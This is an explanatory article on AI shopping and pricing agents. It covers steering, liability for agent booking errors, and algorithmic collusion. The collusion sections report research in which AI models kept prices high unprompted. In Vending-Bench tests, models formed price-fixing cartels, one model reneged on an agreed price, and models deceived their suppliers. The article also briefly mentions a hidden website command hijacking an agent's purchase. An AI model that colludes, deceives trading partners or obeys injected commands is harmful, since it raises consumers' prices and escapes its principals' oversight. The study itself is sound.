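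Without AI, she compares A with C. A is worth $80 more, which she counts as $40, and costs $39 more, so she buys A and is $55 better off. The assistant instead shows her A and B, with A ranked first. A is now $5 cheaper and would leave her $60 better off, while B would leave her $45 better off. But A is worth $40 more than B, which she counts as $20, and costs $25 more, so she buys B and ends up $10 worse off than she was without AI.

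Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. It affects only some buyers. In the version where the shop sells A and C, consumers as a group gain from the assistant wherever the model has a stable set of prices. The assistant could have helped this buyer by showing her A and C, because she would then have chosen A. But that would have meant hiding the second-best product, which would be hard to tell apart from steering.

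An agent that makes the choice itself would buy A and avoid the paradox. But because the agent gives quality its full weight, the maker of the best product can sometimes respond by raising its price, and loyal buyers then pay more. The shop also has its own interests, since it earns commission only on the two products it sells. The AI design it prefers can leave consumers better or worse off than its best arrangement without AI.

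These results are theoretical and depend on people misjudging price and quality. If buyers weighed both correctly, the recommending assistant and the agent that chooses would lead to the same purchases. The model is still a useful warning for anyone who tests agents, because this assistant would have passed a test that checks only whether the best product came first.

### Can competition keep providers honest?

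Providers can reasonably answer concerns about steering by saying that customers who get bad advice will leave. How much this deters steering depends on how the provider earns its money. Suppose a customer makes ten purchases a year like the one between products A and B. Honest advice earns the provider $20 in commissions, and steering earns it $100. If she also pays $240 a year for a subscription, the provider earns $260 from her with honest advice and $340 with steering. Steering then earns less than honest advice if it drives away more than about 24% of customers. If the agent is free, steering earns less only if it drives away more than 80%.

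Customers will leave only if they can tell the advice is bad. Most people in the e-book experiment could not, and the staff in Anthropic's trading trial barely noticed when they had the weaker agent. Reputation should work best for things people buy often and can judge quickly, such as groceries, and for companies that check what they spend. It will work poorly for mortgages, which most people take out only a few times and find hard to compare. Even customers who notice bad advice may stay because of lock-in, or find that every rival earns commissions too.

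Human brokers also steer their clients, as the evidence on estate agents' commissions suggests, so a biased AI agent could still be an improvement. AI models also do not seem unusually persuasive. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found them about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. The larger difference is that a provider can change the advice millions of people receive by editing one set of instructions, while a dishonest estate agent can mislead only his own clients. Human agents may also owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty, and Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* proposes extending that duty to AI agents that do the same jobs.

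However, AI agents are easier to test. Researchers had to infer estate agents' steering from records of past listings, but Wu and colleagues could put the same request to a model 100 times and change only the customer's wealth or the airline's commission. Such tests are most useful when researchers can examine the agent that customers use, including the provider's hidden instructions.

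## Who is liable when an AI agent gets it wrong?

An agent can make an expensive mistake even when nobody has tried to influence it. Suppose a traveller asks her assistant agent for a flight to Lisbon on 12 June. The agent notes the date as 12/06, later reads it as month/day, and books a flight for 6 December. The non-refundable ticket costs $900. She notices the mistake three days later, too late for the free 24-hour cancellation that US airlines commonly offer.

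Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that the consumer agent Instinct has already cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query and run up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant.

The $900 loss could fall on the traveller, the agent provider, the airline, the bank that issued her card, or an insurer. Under current law, the traveller would probably bear most of it.

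### Does the ticket bind her?

In the United States, liability depends partly on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what the programs did. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The traveller therefore cannot escape the contract just because she never agreed to fly in December.

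The drafters had in mind software that follows preset rules, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low. They foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", but left courts to decide how the Act should apply to those programs.

Under Section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can cancel if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return whatever she received, and not have benefited from it. If the traveller had typed the wrong date herself on a website with no confirmation page, this rule could have saved her $900, and the airline could not have removed the rule by contract. But the drafters' comments limit the rule to mistakes made by people. Her agent made this mistake, and the airline's website probably showed it a confirmation page anyway.

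The ordinary law of mistake then applies, and it rarely lets one side cancel because of its own error unless the other side caused the error or had reason to know about it. A booking for 6 December looks normal to the airline. The traveller would have a better case if her agent had told the airline's service agent that she was flying to a wedding on 13 June. Sellers whose agents talk to customers' agents may therefore have reason to know about more mistakes than they do now.

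EU consumer law might give her a simpler way out of the contract. An online contract does not bind a customer unless the trader makes sure that she explicitly acknowledges her obligation to pay, usually by clicking a clearly labelled button. This rule covers flights, although the usual 14-day right to withdraw from an online purchase does not. It is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for a consumer, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026). There is no button to click when an agent orders directly from a seller's computers. If courts decide that only a person can acknowledge the payment, consumers could back out of ticket purchases their agents made, and airlines would have a strong reason to require a person to click.

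### If the assistant were a person

Lawyers have centuries of experience with human assistants who buy the wrong thing. An assistant has actual authority to do what his employer told him to do, and apparent authority to do what the employer's conduct leads others to think he may do. If an employer tells her assistant to book a flight for June, he has no actual authority to book one for December. But if she gave him her card and airline account, the airline can reasonably assume he may choose the date. She then has to pay the airline, and can claim the $900 from the assistant because he ignored her instructions.

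With an AI agent, she still owes the airline, but the software has no money and she cannot sue it. US agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant. If she has a claim, it must be against a company.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. That works well for a chatbot on an airline's website, because the airline clearly deployed it. It is less helpful for an assistant agent, because the traveller sent the agent to the airline, but the provider built it, runs it and can change how it handles dates. If the traveller counts as the deployer, she has nobody to claim from.

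### The agent provider

The provider is usually in the best position to prevent the mistake. It could make the agent write the month as a word, as in "12 June", or ask the traveller to confirm the date before paying for a non-refundable ticket. A single fix would protect all the provider's users. Economists who study law often recommend placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which here suggests the provider.

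The agent provider's contract probably leaves the traveller with most or all of the loss. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard contracts with AI vendors cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under the same cap, a traveller who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $900 loss, and one who uses a free agent could recover nothing.

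Consumer law limits such terms in some countries. In the UK, a business cannot completely exclude its duty to provide a service to consumers with reasonable care and skill. The provider could argue that reasonable care does not mean perfection, particularly if its agent gets 499 dates in 500 right. But confusing 12/06 with 06/12 is a familiar mistake that is easy to prevent, so it would be harder to excuse than an obscure one.

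The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also expects providers to plan for such mistakes. In a case study of a personal shopping agent, *Agentic AI and consumers* recommends mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, detailed logs, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. The CMA can fine companies that break consumer law up to 10% of their annual global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). A possible fine gives a provider good reason to add a confirmation step, but it would not by itself refund the traveller.

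A provider may also point to its warnings that AI makes mistakes. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a case in which such warnings helped a Chinese developer. A chatbot gave a user, Liang, the wrong location for a university campus, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a legally recognised promise on its developer's behalf. It also found that the developer had met its obligations, partly by warning users about inaccurate answers.

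Such warnings should count for less when an agent spends money. Liang could check the campus address before relying on it, and eventually did, but the traveller may learn of her agent's mistake only after the airline has charged her card.

### Product liability

Product liability looks promising for the traveller because she would not have to prove that the provider was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes that a defective AI system placed on the market after 9 December 2026 can trigger strict liability under the directive. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

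However, the directive covers only injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. A wasted $900 is a purely financial loss, so the directive doesn't cover it. If the agent had instead deleted the traveller's family photographs while tidying her email, she might have a claim.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI obtain evidence from companies and prove that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal makes little difference to the traveller, because the proposal covered only claims outside contracts and she has a contract with her provider. The directive would have mattered more to people harmed by an agent they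 never chose to use.

California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the customer was partly to blame, for example because she gave confusing instructions.

### The airline

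The airline sold the ticket that the agent ordered, so it has no obvious reason to pay unless its own software misled the customer.

The best-known example began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid more than C$1,600 for two flights, applied within a week and got no refund.

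In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

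The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. A beauty-treatment company's chatbot had falsely told visitors that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material. The court rejected both arguments. The judges saw the chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to communicate with customers and could control. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The judges allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

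Neither ruling would make the airline pay for the date mistake, because the traveller's agent made it. The rulings would help her if the airline's chatbot had said that she could change the ticket for free. Even then, the airline might argue that relying on the chatbot was less reasonable for her agent than for Moffatt, because software can read the full fare rules in a second.

Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would work, because Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never gave him the relevant text. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling. A US traveller might also find it harder to sue an airline than another seller, because federal law blocks many state-law claims about fares.

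Sellers have begun to write terms that make customers responsible for what AI agents buy. Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that customers are responsible for orders placed by its own Gemini-powered shopping assistant, including mistaken ones. Target does not guarantee that the agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances", according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). Target chose the assistant and can test it, but customers can only watch what it buys. If courts upheld the terms, Target would be less liable for its assistant's orders than Air Canada was for what its chatbot said about a fare.

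Other sellers refuse to deal with outside agents at all. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reports that United cited security risks and federal rules. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United's chief executive wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers, and that United can cancel any reservation an unauthorised agent made. A traveller could therefore lose her seat even if her agent booked the right date.

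### The bank that issued her card

Card rules protect customers much more when a stranger uses their card than when they have handed over control of it. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which covers debit cards, a US customer's liability for an unauthorised payment is usually limited to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. But a payment generally counts as authorised if she gave the card or login to the person who used it and had not told her bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The credit card rules also have a $50 limit and depend on whether the user had her authority.

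CBA, a US trade association for retail banks, concluded from a symposium with banks, merchants, payment networks and consumer advocates that existing protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". The table applies the usual rules to four versions of the flight purchase.

| What happened | Would the bank probably refund her? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief bought a ticket with her card number | Yes | She gave nobody permission to pay |
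| The airline went bankrupt before the flight | Yes, if she paid by credit card | She paid for something she will not receive |
| Her agent booked the wrong date | No | She let the agent pay, and the airline will provide the flight it ordered |
| A hidden command on a website made her agent buy a ticket for a stranger | Unclear | She let the agent pay, but not for this, and she gained nothing |

Signed payment authorisations could make such disputes easier to settle. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the traveller's signed mandate might authorise "one flight to Lisbon on 12 June, up to $900". If the agent then buys a ticket for December, the record shows that it exceeded her instructions. A vaguer mandate, such as "a flight to Lisbon this year, up to $1,000", would make the purchase look authorised. In both cases, the mandate is only evidence of what she approved, and another rule has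 to determine who pays.

Visa and Mastercard introduced their own systems for agent payments in 2025. These give an agent a separate payment credential, so the bank can tell that an agent is paying and can enforce a spending limit. This helps against theft, but a $900 limit would not have stopped this purchase. Ordinary card disputes cover fraud, missing or misdescribed goods, and billing errors, and an agent's misunderstanding doesn't fit any of these categories well.

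A bank could offer a refund anyway to attract customers. It would then have to recover the money from the airline, which did nothing wrong, or from the agent provider, which may have no contract with the bank. Otherwise it would cover the loss itself and probably pass it on through fees.

### Insurers

The traveller's insurance probably won't help. Ordinary policies cover listed events, such as illness, and a booking mistake is rarely one of them. "Cancel for any reason" cover is broader but more expensive, and often refunds 50% to 75% of the cost, which would be $450 to $675 of her $900 if she bought the cover in time.

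The provider's insurance also may not cover the mistake. General liability policies cover injury and damage to property, not a customer's wasted ticket. Policies for professional errors may fit better, but they differ on whether an AI mistake counts. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Insurers are cautious partly because AI agents can all start making the same mistake at once, which thousands of human travel agents don't do. Suppose a provider's agents book 30,000 flights a day at $900 each and get one in 500 wrong. That makes 60 mistakes and $54,000 of losses a day, which an insurer can price easily. If a faulty update raises the error rate to one in 20, a single day's losses reach $1.35 million.

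In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced an insurance policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected. Such a policy could cover losses from the day with the faulty update, but it might not cover those from the usual 60 mistakes a day, which the provider or its customers would have to pay.

### When several agents share one mistake

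Suppose now that the mistake involves more than one agent. The traveller's assistant writes "12/06", meaning 12 June, and passes the job to another company's booking agent, which reads the date as 6 December. The airline's service agent confirms "6 December", and the assistant files the confirmation without checking it against her request. The assistant's provider can blame the booking agent for misreading the date, the booking company can blame the assistant for writing it ambiguously, and the airline can say it confirmed the order correctly.

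The traveller has little chance of proving which company was at fault. The relevant logs belong to three companies, and an expert might charge $2,000 to examine them, more than twice what she lost. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by a group of UK regulators, warns that agents may be "black boxes", particularly when several work together, and that users may struggle to contest the agents' decisions. Even if a court held each company responsible for a third of the loss, she might have to pursue three claims for $300 each.

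This accountability gap is smaller when one company has to answer to the customer for everyone it uses. The Hamm court took roughly this approach when it did not let the beauty company avoid responsibility by pointing to its contractor. UK law does the same. *Agentic AI and consumers* explains that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if a third party supplied, trained or hosted the system. The business can then try to recover what it paid from its supplier, using contracts and records that the customer has never seen.

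An assistant's provider could be liable for the whole chain in the same way, because it chose the booking agent and can require logs from it. This fails if the traveller connected the two agents herself, since neither provider chose the other. A provider might also limit its risk by restricting its assistant to a few approved partners. The traveller would then have fewer options, and the provider would have more control over who can reach her.

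### Does liability decide who survives?

If agent providers refuse liability, customers who want somebody to pay when things go wrong may stay with banks, merchants and licensed professionals, though that depends heavily on how large and frequent the losses are. Providers that accept liability may have to do much of what those intermediaries do now.

Suppose a travel agency charges $30 a booking and pays for its mistakes, while an AI agent is free but doesn't pay for its mistakes. If a mistake loses the traveller a $900 ticket, the traveller is better off on average with the AI agent unless it makes more than one mistake in 30 bookings. At one mistake in 500, the average loss is $1.80 a booking, and most people would accept that risk to save $30. A promise to pay for mistakes would not be enough to keep this travel agency in business.

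A promise to cover losses is worth more when a mistake could ruin someone. If an AI agent makes a $40,000 mistake in one of every 500 house purchases, the average loss is $80 per purchase. But few families could absorb a $40,000 loss, so many would pay far more than $80 to have an insured professional check the contract. However, insurance agents and estate agents survived the internet even though they generally didn't bear such losses.

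Busch warns that unclear rules could undermine trust and become a major obstacle to agentic commerce. However, according to Direct Message News, Instinct was seeking a valuation close to Lufthansa's despite the cancelled flight and the restaurant fee. That is evidence of investors' confidence, not consumers', but it suggests that companies can grow before anyone has settled who pays for their mistakes.

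The second prediction looks stronger. If an agent made one mistake in every 500 bookings, its provider could refund every wrong ticket for $1.80 a booking, less than most booking fees. But some travellers would change their plans and blame the agent. If one in 100 got a refund this way, false claims would cost $9 a booking, five times as much as the real mistakes. The provider would need staff or software to judge claims, money in reserve for a faulty update, and agreements with airlines about changing tickets. Travel agencies and card companies already do this kind of work.

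Some providers may take on such duties without intending to. Under EU law, the organiser of a package holiday is responsible for the whole trip, including the parts other companies provide. Busch asks how terms such as "package" and "organiser" apply when an agent puts the trip together. If an agent sells the traveller a flight and a hotel at a single price, a court might decide that the agent's provider is the organiser. The provider would then be responsible if the hotel was closed, even if the agent had booked exactly what the traveller asked for.

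## Can AI agents collude without being told to?

In what economists call algorithmic collusion, competing shops' pricing algorithms interact and keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. Customers get no sign that anything is wrong, because every shop looks equally expensive. This could cancel much of the benefit of easy search, since an agent that compares every shop in a second saves its user nothing if all the shops charge the same high price.

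In simulated markets, AI models have often reached collusive prices without being told to collude. There is less evidence from real markets, and it concerns older pricing software.

### Why a shop might not undercut its rival

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones and set their prices once a week. If both charge a high price, each earns $50 a week. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns $80 that week. The other shop then cuts its price too, and from then on each earns $30 a week.

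Undercutting therefore gains a shop $30 once and costs it $20 in every later week. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 30δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.6.

A shop that values a dollar earned next week at 60 cents or more today does better to keep its price high, provided it expects its rival to do the same and to retaliate against a price cut. This is called tacit collusion, and it doesn't require the shops to contact each other.

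Almost every business values next week's dollar at more than 99 cents, so collusion would be possible nearly everywhere if it required only patience. But somebody has to raise the price first and risk losing customers, a shop may not notice its rival's secret discounts, and new competitors may arrive. More sellers also make collusion harder, because each gets a smaller share of the high profits and can win more customers by undercutting. Pricing software removes some of these obstacles because it can check rivals' prices every minute and respond at once, so an undercutter gets a few minutes of extra sales instead of a week's.

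Researchers often measure collusion with a profit index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn when each picks its most profitable price for a single period, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set all the prices. If the headphone shops could earn at most $50 a week each and actually earn $42, the index is (42 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 0.6, or 60%. The index measures the sellers' gain and can understate the harm to buyers. If sellers raise prices above the monopoly level, buyers are worse off, but the index falls because the sellers lose so many customers that their profits drop.

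### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied pricing programs that use a simple kind of AI called Q-learning. Each program starts by trying prices more or less at random, records how much each one earns after different recent prices, and gradually settles on those that earn the most. The programs competed repeatedly in a simulated market and could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. Their extra profit averaged about 85% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

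High prices alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price in response, and after a few periods both programs gradually raised their prices again. The theory of tacit collusion predicts this pattern of punishment and forgiveness.

High prices may also arise without collusion. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin in which high prices come from too little exploration, and forcing the programs to try more prices brings prices closer to the competitive level. Buyers pay too much in either case, but changing the software might be enough to fix a failure to explore.

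The result also depends on the type of program. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a tougher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. Most pairs ended up close to the competitive price, but one program, UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself.

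### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) had no data on which stations had adopted the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a chain-wide decision depends less on conditions at any one station.

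Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers or cut their costs, stations without competitors should have gained too. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that in areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The margin is only part of the price, so if a station earned 8 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, a 28% higher margin would add about 2 cents, or 1.6%, to the price.

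Because the researchers never saw the software, they could not tell whether the programs had learned to avoid price wars on their own or whether competing stations had bought the same product, designed to set high prices.

### Language models that set prices

A language model's initial training includes a great deal of writing about business, so it may not need long training in setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to use in the next period. Its instructions did not explain how demand worked, say that its competitor was a computer, or mention collusion.

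The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that goal, while the second pointed out that a lower price usually sells more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

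The models' notes suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid price wars. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. It then set substantially higher prices, so the notes affected what the models charged.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of 43%. The average price was about 22% above the competitive one.

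In theory, a model that gives less weight to future profits should have less reason to collude. But telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits left prices almost unchanged, and it wrote about price wars more often in its notes. The formula for δ shows when collusion can be profitable, but it may be a poor guide to how a language model will respond to a particular instruction.

### When the sellers differ

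Most of these experiments gave every seller the same AI, whereas real competitors may use different products. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test whether such differences break collusion. They told "patient" agents to care about long-run profit. The last column applies the results to headphones that would cost $100 in a competitive market.

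| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Price of the headphones |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | $122 |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% | $110 |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% | $107 |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% | $108 |
| Three patient agents | 36% | $136 |
| Four patient agents | 11% | $111 |
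| Five patient agents | 3% | $103 |

Prices stayed 21% above the competitive level even when a larger model competed with a smaller one. The larger model led, and the smaller one followed.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives less reason to expect that a mix of models or a larger number of sellers will limit collusion. Lee put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit-gain index was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers gained no extra profit, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, so buyers did badly there too.

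Mixing the models did not generally reduce collusion. Only markets with one seller per model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined.

Keppo and colleagues' agents differed in their goals, their information or their type of algorithm, while Lee's had the same instructions and saw the same kind of data. If sellers buy AI from different companies but all give it the same instructions, customers may therefore get very little protection. The contrast between 11% with four DeepSeek agents and an index of 79% with four Claude agents also makes it hard to say how many sellers would be safe.

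How a company sets up its AI also affects whether prices stay high. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that chose a price every period after reading the full price history kept prices high, even when the cheapest seller got every sale. When the competing models instead read a summary of their own results and updated their pricing plans only every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

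### Agents that email each other

In all the experiments described so far, agents could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can also email one another.

Jurcys and Fenwick describe a business simulation run, reported in February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations by the company, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

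Cartels between models can also collapse as ordinary cartels do, when one member undercuts the agreed price. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's description of a July 2026 test in which three models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle to sell from their machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If the three machines sold 90 bottles a day between them, each would sell 30 at $2.15 and earn $19.50. A machine that won every customer at $2.14 would earn $57.60 a day until the others responded.

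Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newer models colluded. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A model can recognise explicit price-fixing as wrong, and developers seem able to train it away. Such training may do little about tacit collusion, where a model only has to decide that a price cut isn't worth the trouble. The sample is also small, at four games between the three new models, and all three deceived their suppliers.

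### One supplier for every competitor

Competitors can also end up with coordinated prices because they all use the same intermediary. Competition lawyers call this hub and spoke. With pricing software, the supplier is the hub and the companies that adopt it are the spokes (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

The best-known example is RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend what each should charge. A landlord in such a system can raise rents with less fear of being undercut, because the recommendations its competitors receive draw on the same data.

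RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Under the settlement, its software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage also had to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. Separately, more than two dozen property companies agreed to pay tenants over $141 million in total. Because the department and RealPage settled, the court in their case did not rule on whether landlords who use the same software have agreed to fix prices.

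Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the government's theory, since prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it when one seller saw less data. The match is imperfect because the settlement takes confidential data away from all of RealPage's customers, while the experiment restricted only one of two sellers.

Shops that use the same AI model might coordinate even without pooling data, for example by downloading the same ready-made pricing instructions. Fish and colleagues also raise the possibility that models could learn about competing sellers if their developer trained them on those sellers' queries. They ruled this out in their own experiments by keeping the queries out of training, but leave open how serious the risk is elsewhere.

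### The same company on both sides

A few companies provide most AI agents, so one company's agents may soon act for many buyers and for the shops they buy from. In Anthropic's office trial, Claude already acted for both the buyers and the sellers.

Suppose a shopper would pay up to $150 for a pair of headphones and the shop would accept $110. In ordinary bargaining, each side tries to hide its limit. A provider that runs both sides' agents could know both limits. If it earns a 5% commission, it gets $7.25 from a sale at $145 and $5.75 from one at $115, so it has a small incentive to prefer the higher price on every sale.

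The provider could also raise prices by weakening competition between shops, even if the shops never communicate. If it runs the pricing agents of five headphone shops, a single change to their common instructions could make all five less willing to undercut one another. Normally a shopper's agent would respond by looking for a sixth shop, but the same provider controls how widely that agent searches.

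Competition between providers limits this only if shoppers notice that they are paying too much. A provider could also promise to keep its buying and selling agents separate, as law firms do with teams whose clients have conflicting interests. An outsider would need access to the provider's systems to check that it had kept the promise.

### Would it happen in a real market?

One objection to the early experiments was that the programs learned too slowly to matter. Q-learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, and at one price change an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, which reached high prices within 300 periods with no special training.

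The complaint that the simulated markets are unrealistic is harder to dismiss. They have a fixed set of sellers, steady costs and usually one product each. Fish and colleagues got similar results when they added random changes in demand or made one firm's product better, but they didn't test the entry of a new competitor or a supplier doubling its prices. The German study shows that pricing software can raise margins in a real market. But it covers petrol, which is unusually easy to compare, and the software came before today's language models. Nobody has comparable field evidence for language models yet, although companies such as Delta Air Lines have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

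A more hopeful argument is that buyers will have agents too. Hadfield and Koh note that these agents may search more easily and know more about what is on offer, which can intensify competition. In the headphone example, a shop that undercut its rival might win customers faster and earn $95 instead of $80 in the first week. Collusion would then hold only if δ were at least 0.69. That higher threshold makes little difference to a shop that values next week's dollar at 99 cents, especially if its rival can match the cut within minutes.

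Buyers' agents would undermine collusion more by negotiating private discounts, because shops cannot punish a rival's price cut that they don't see. This would not work if the shops' shared software supplier could see the discounts.

### The law looks for an agreement

US antitrust law bans agreements to fix prices, but it generally allows a company to watch its competitors and charge what they charge. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may keep matching each other's posted prices. A court could hardly order one of them to ignore the other's prices, and if it banned high prices themselves, it would have to decide what the right price was.

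Investigators of human cartels look for meetings, phone calls and emails. Separate pricing agents that settle on a high price may leave none of these, and perhaps nobody at either company intended the result. Fish and colleagues imagine a careful merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead the merchant to collude. When they tested this, ChatGPT answered no, although a model from the same family had done something very similar to colluding in their experiments.

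Collusion through shared software is easier to challenge under antitrust law, but such challenges can still fail. In August 2025 a US appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued over pricing software used by several Las Vegas hotels. Each hotel had licensed the software separately, and the court did not treat those licences as an unlawful restraint on competition.

EU law also covers "concerted practices", which can exist without a formal agreement. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. If an AI agent reads such a message and no person sees it, a court will have to decide whether the agency knew of it.

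Agents that email each other, as in the vending machine tests, look much more like an ordinary cartel. Even there, Jurcys and Fenwick warn that it may be impossible to attribute intent, in the traditional sense, to an AI system, and difficult to distinguish tacit from explicit collusion. It may also be unclear which company to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, a rule aimed at whoever raised the price first would miss the companies that gained most. Gemini raised prices the most but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took more of the sales.

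The UK's Competition and Markets Authority holds a business responsible for the prices its AI agent sets, as it does for other work the business gives to the agent. *Agentic AI and consumers* adds that businesses must understand, test and govern the systems they use. Neither point changes the underlying law, so parallel pricing without any contact is still not an offence.

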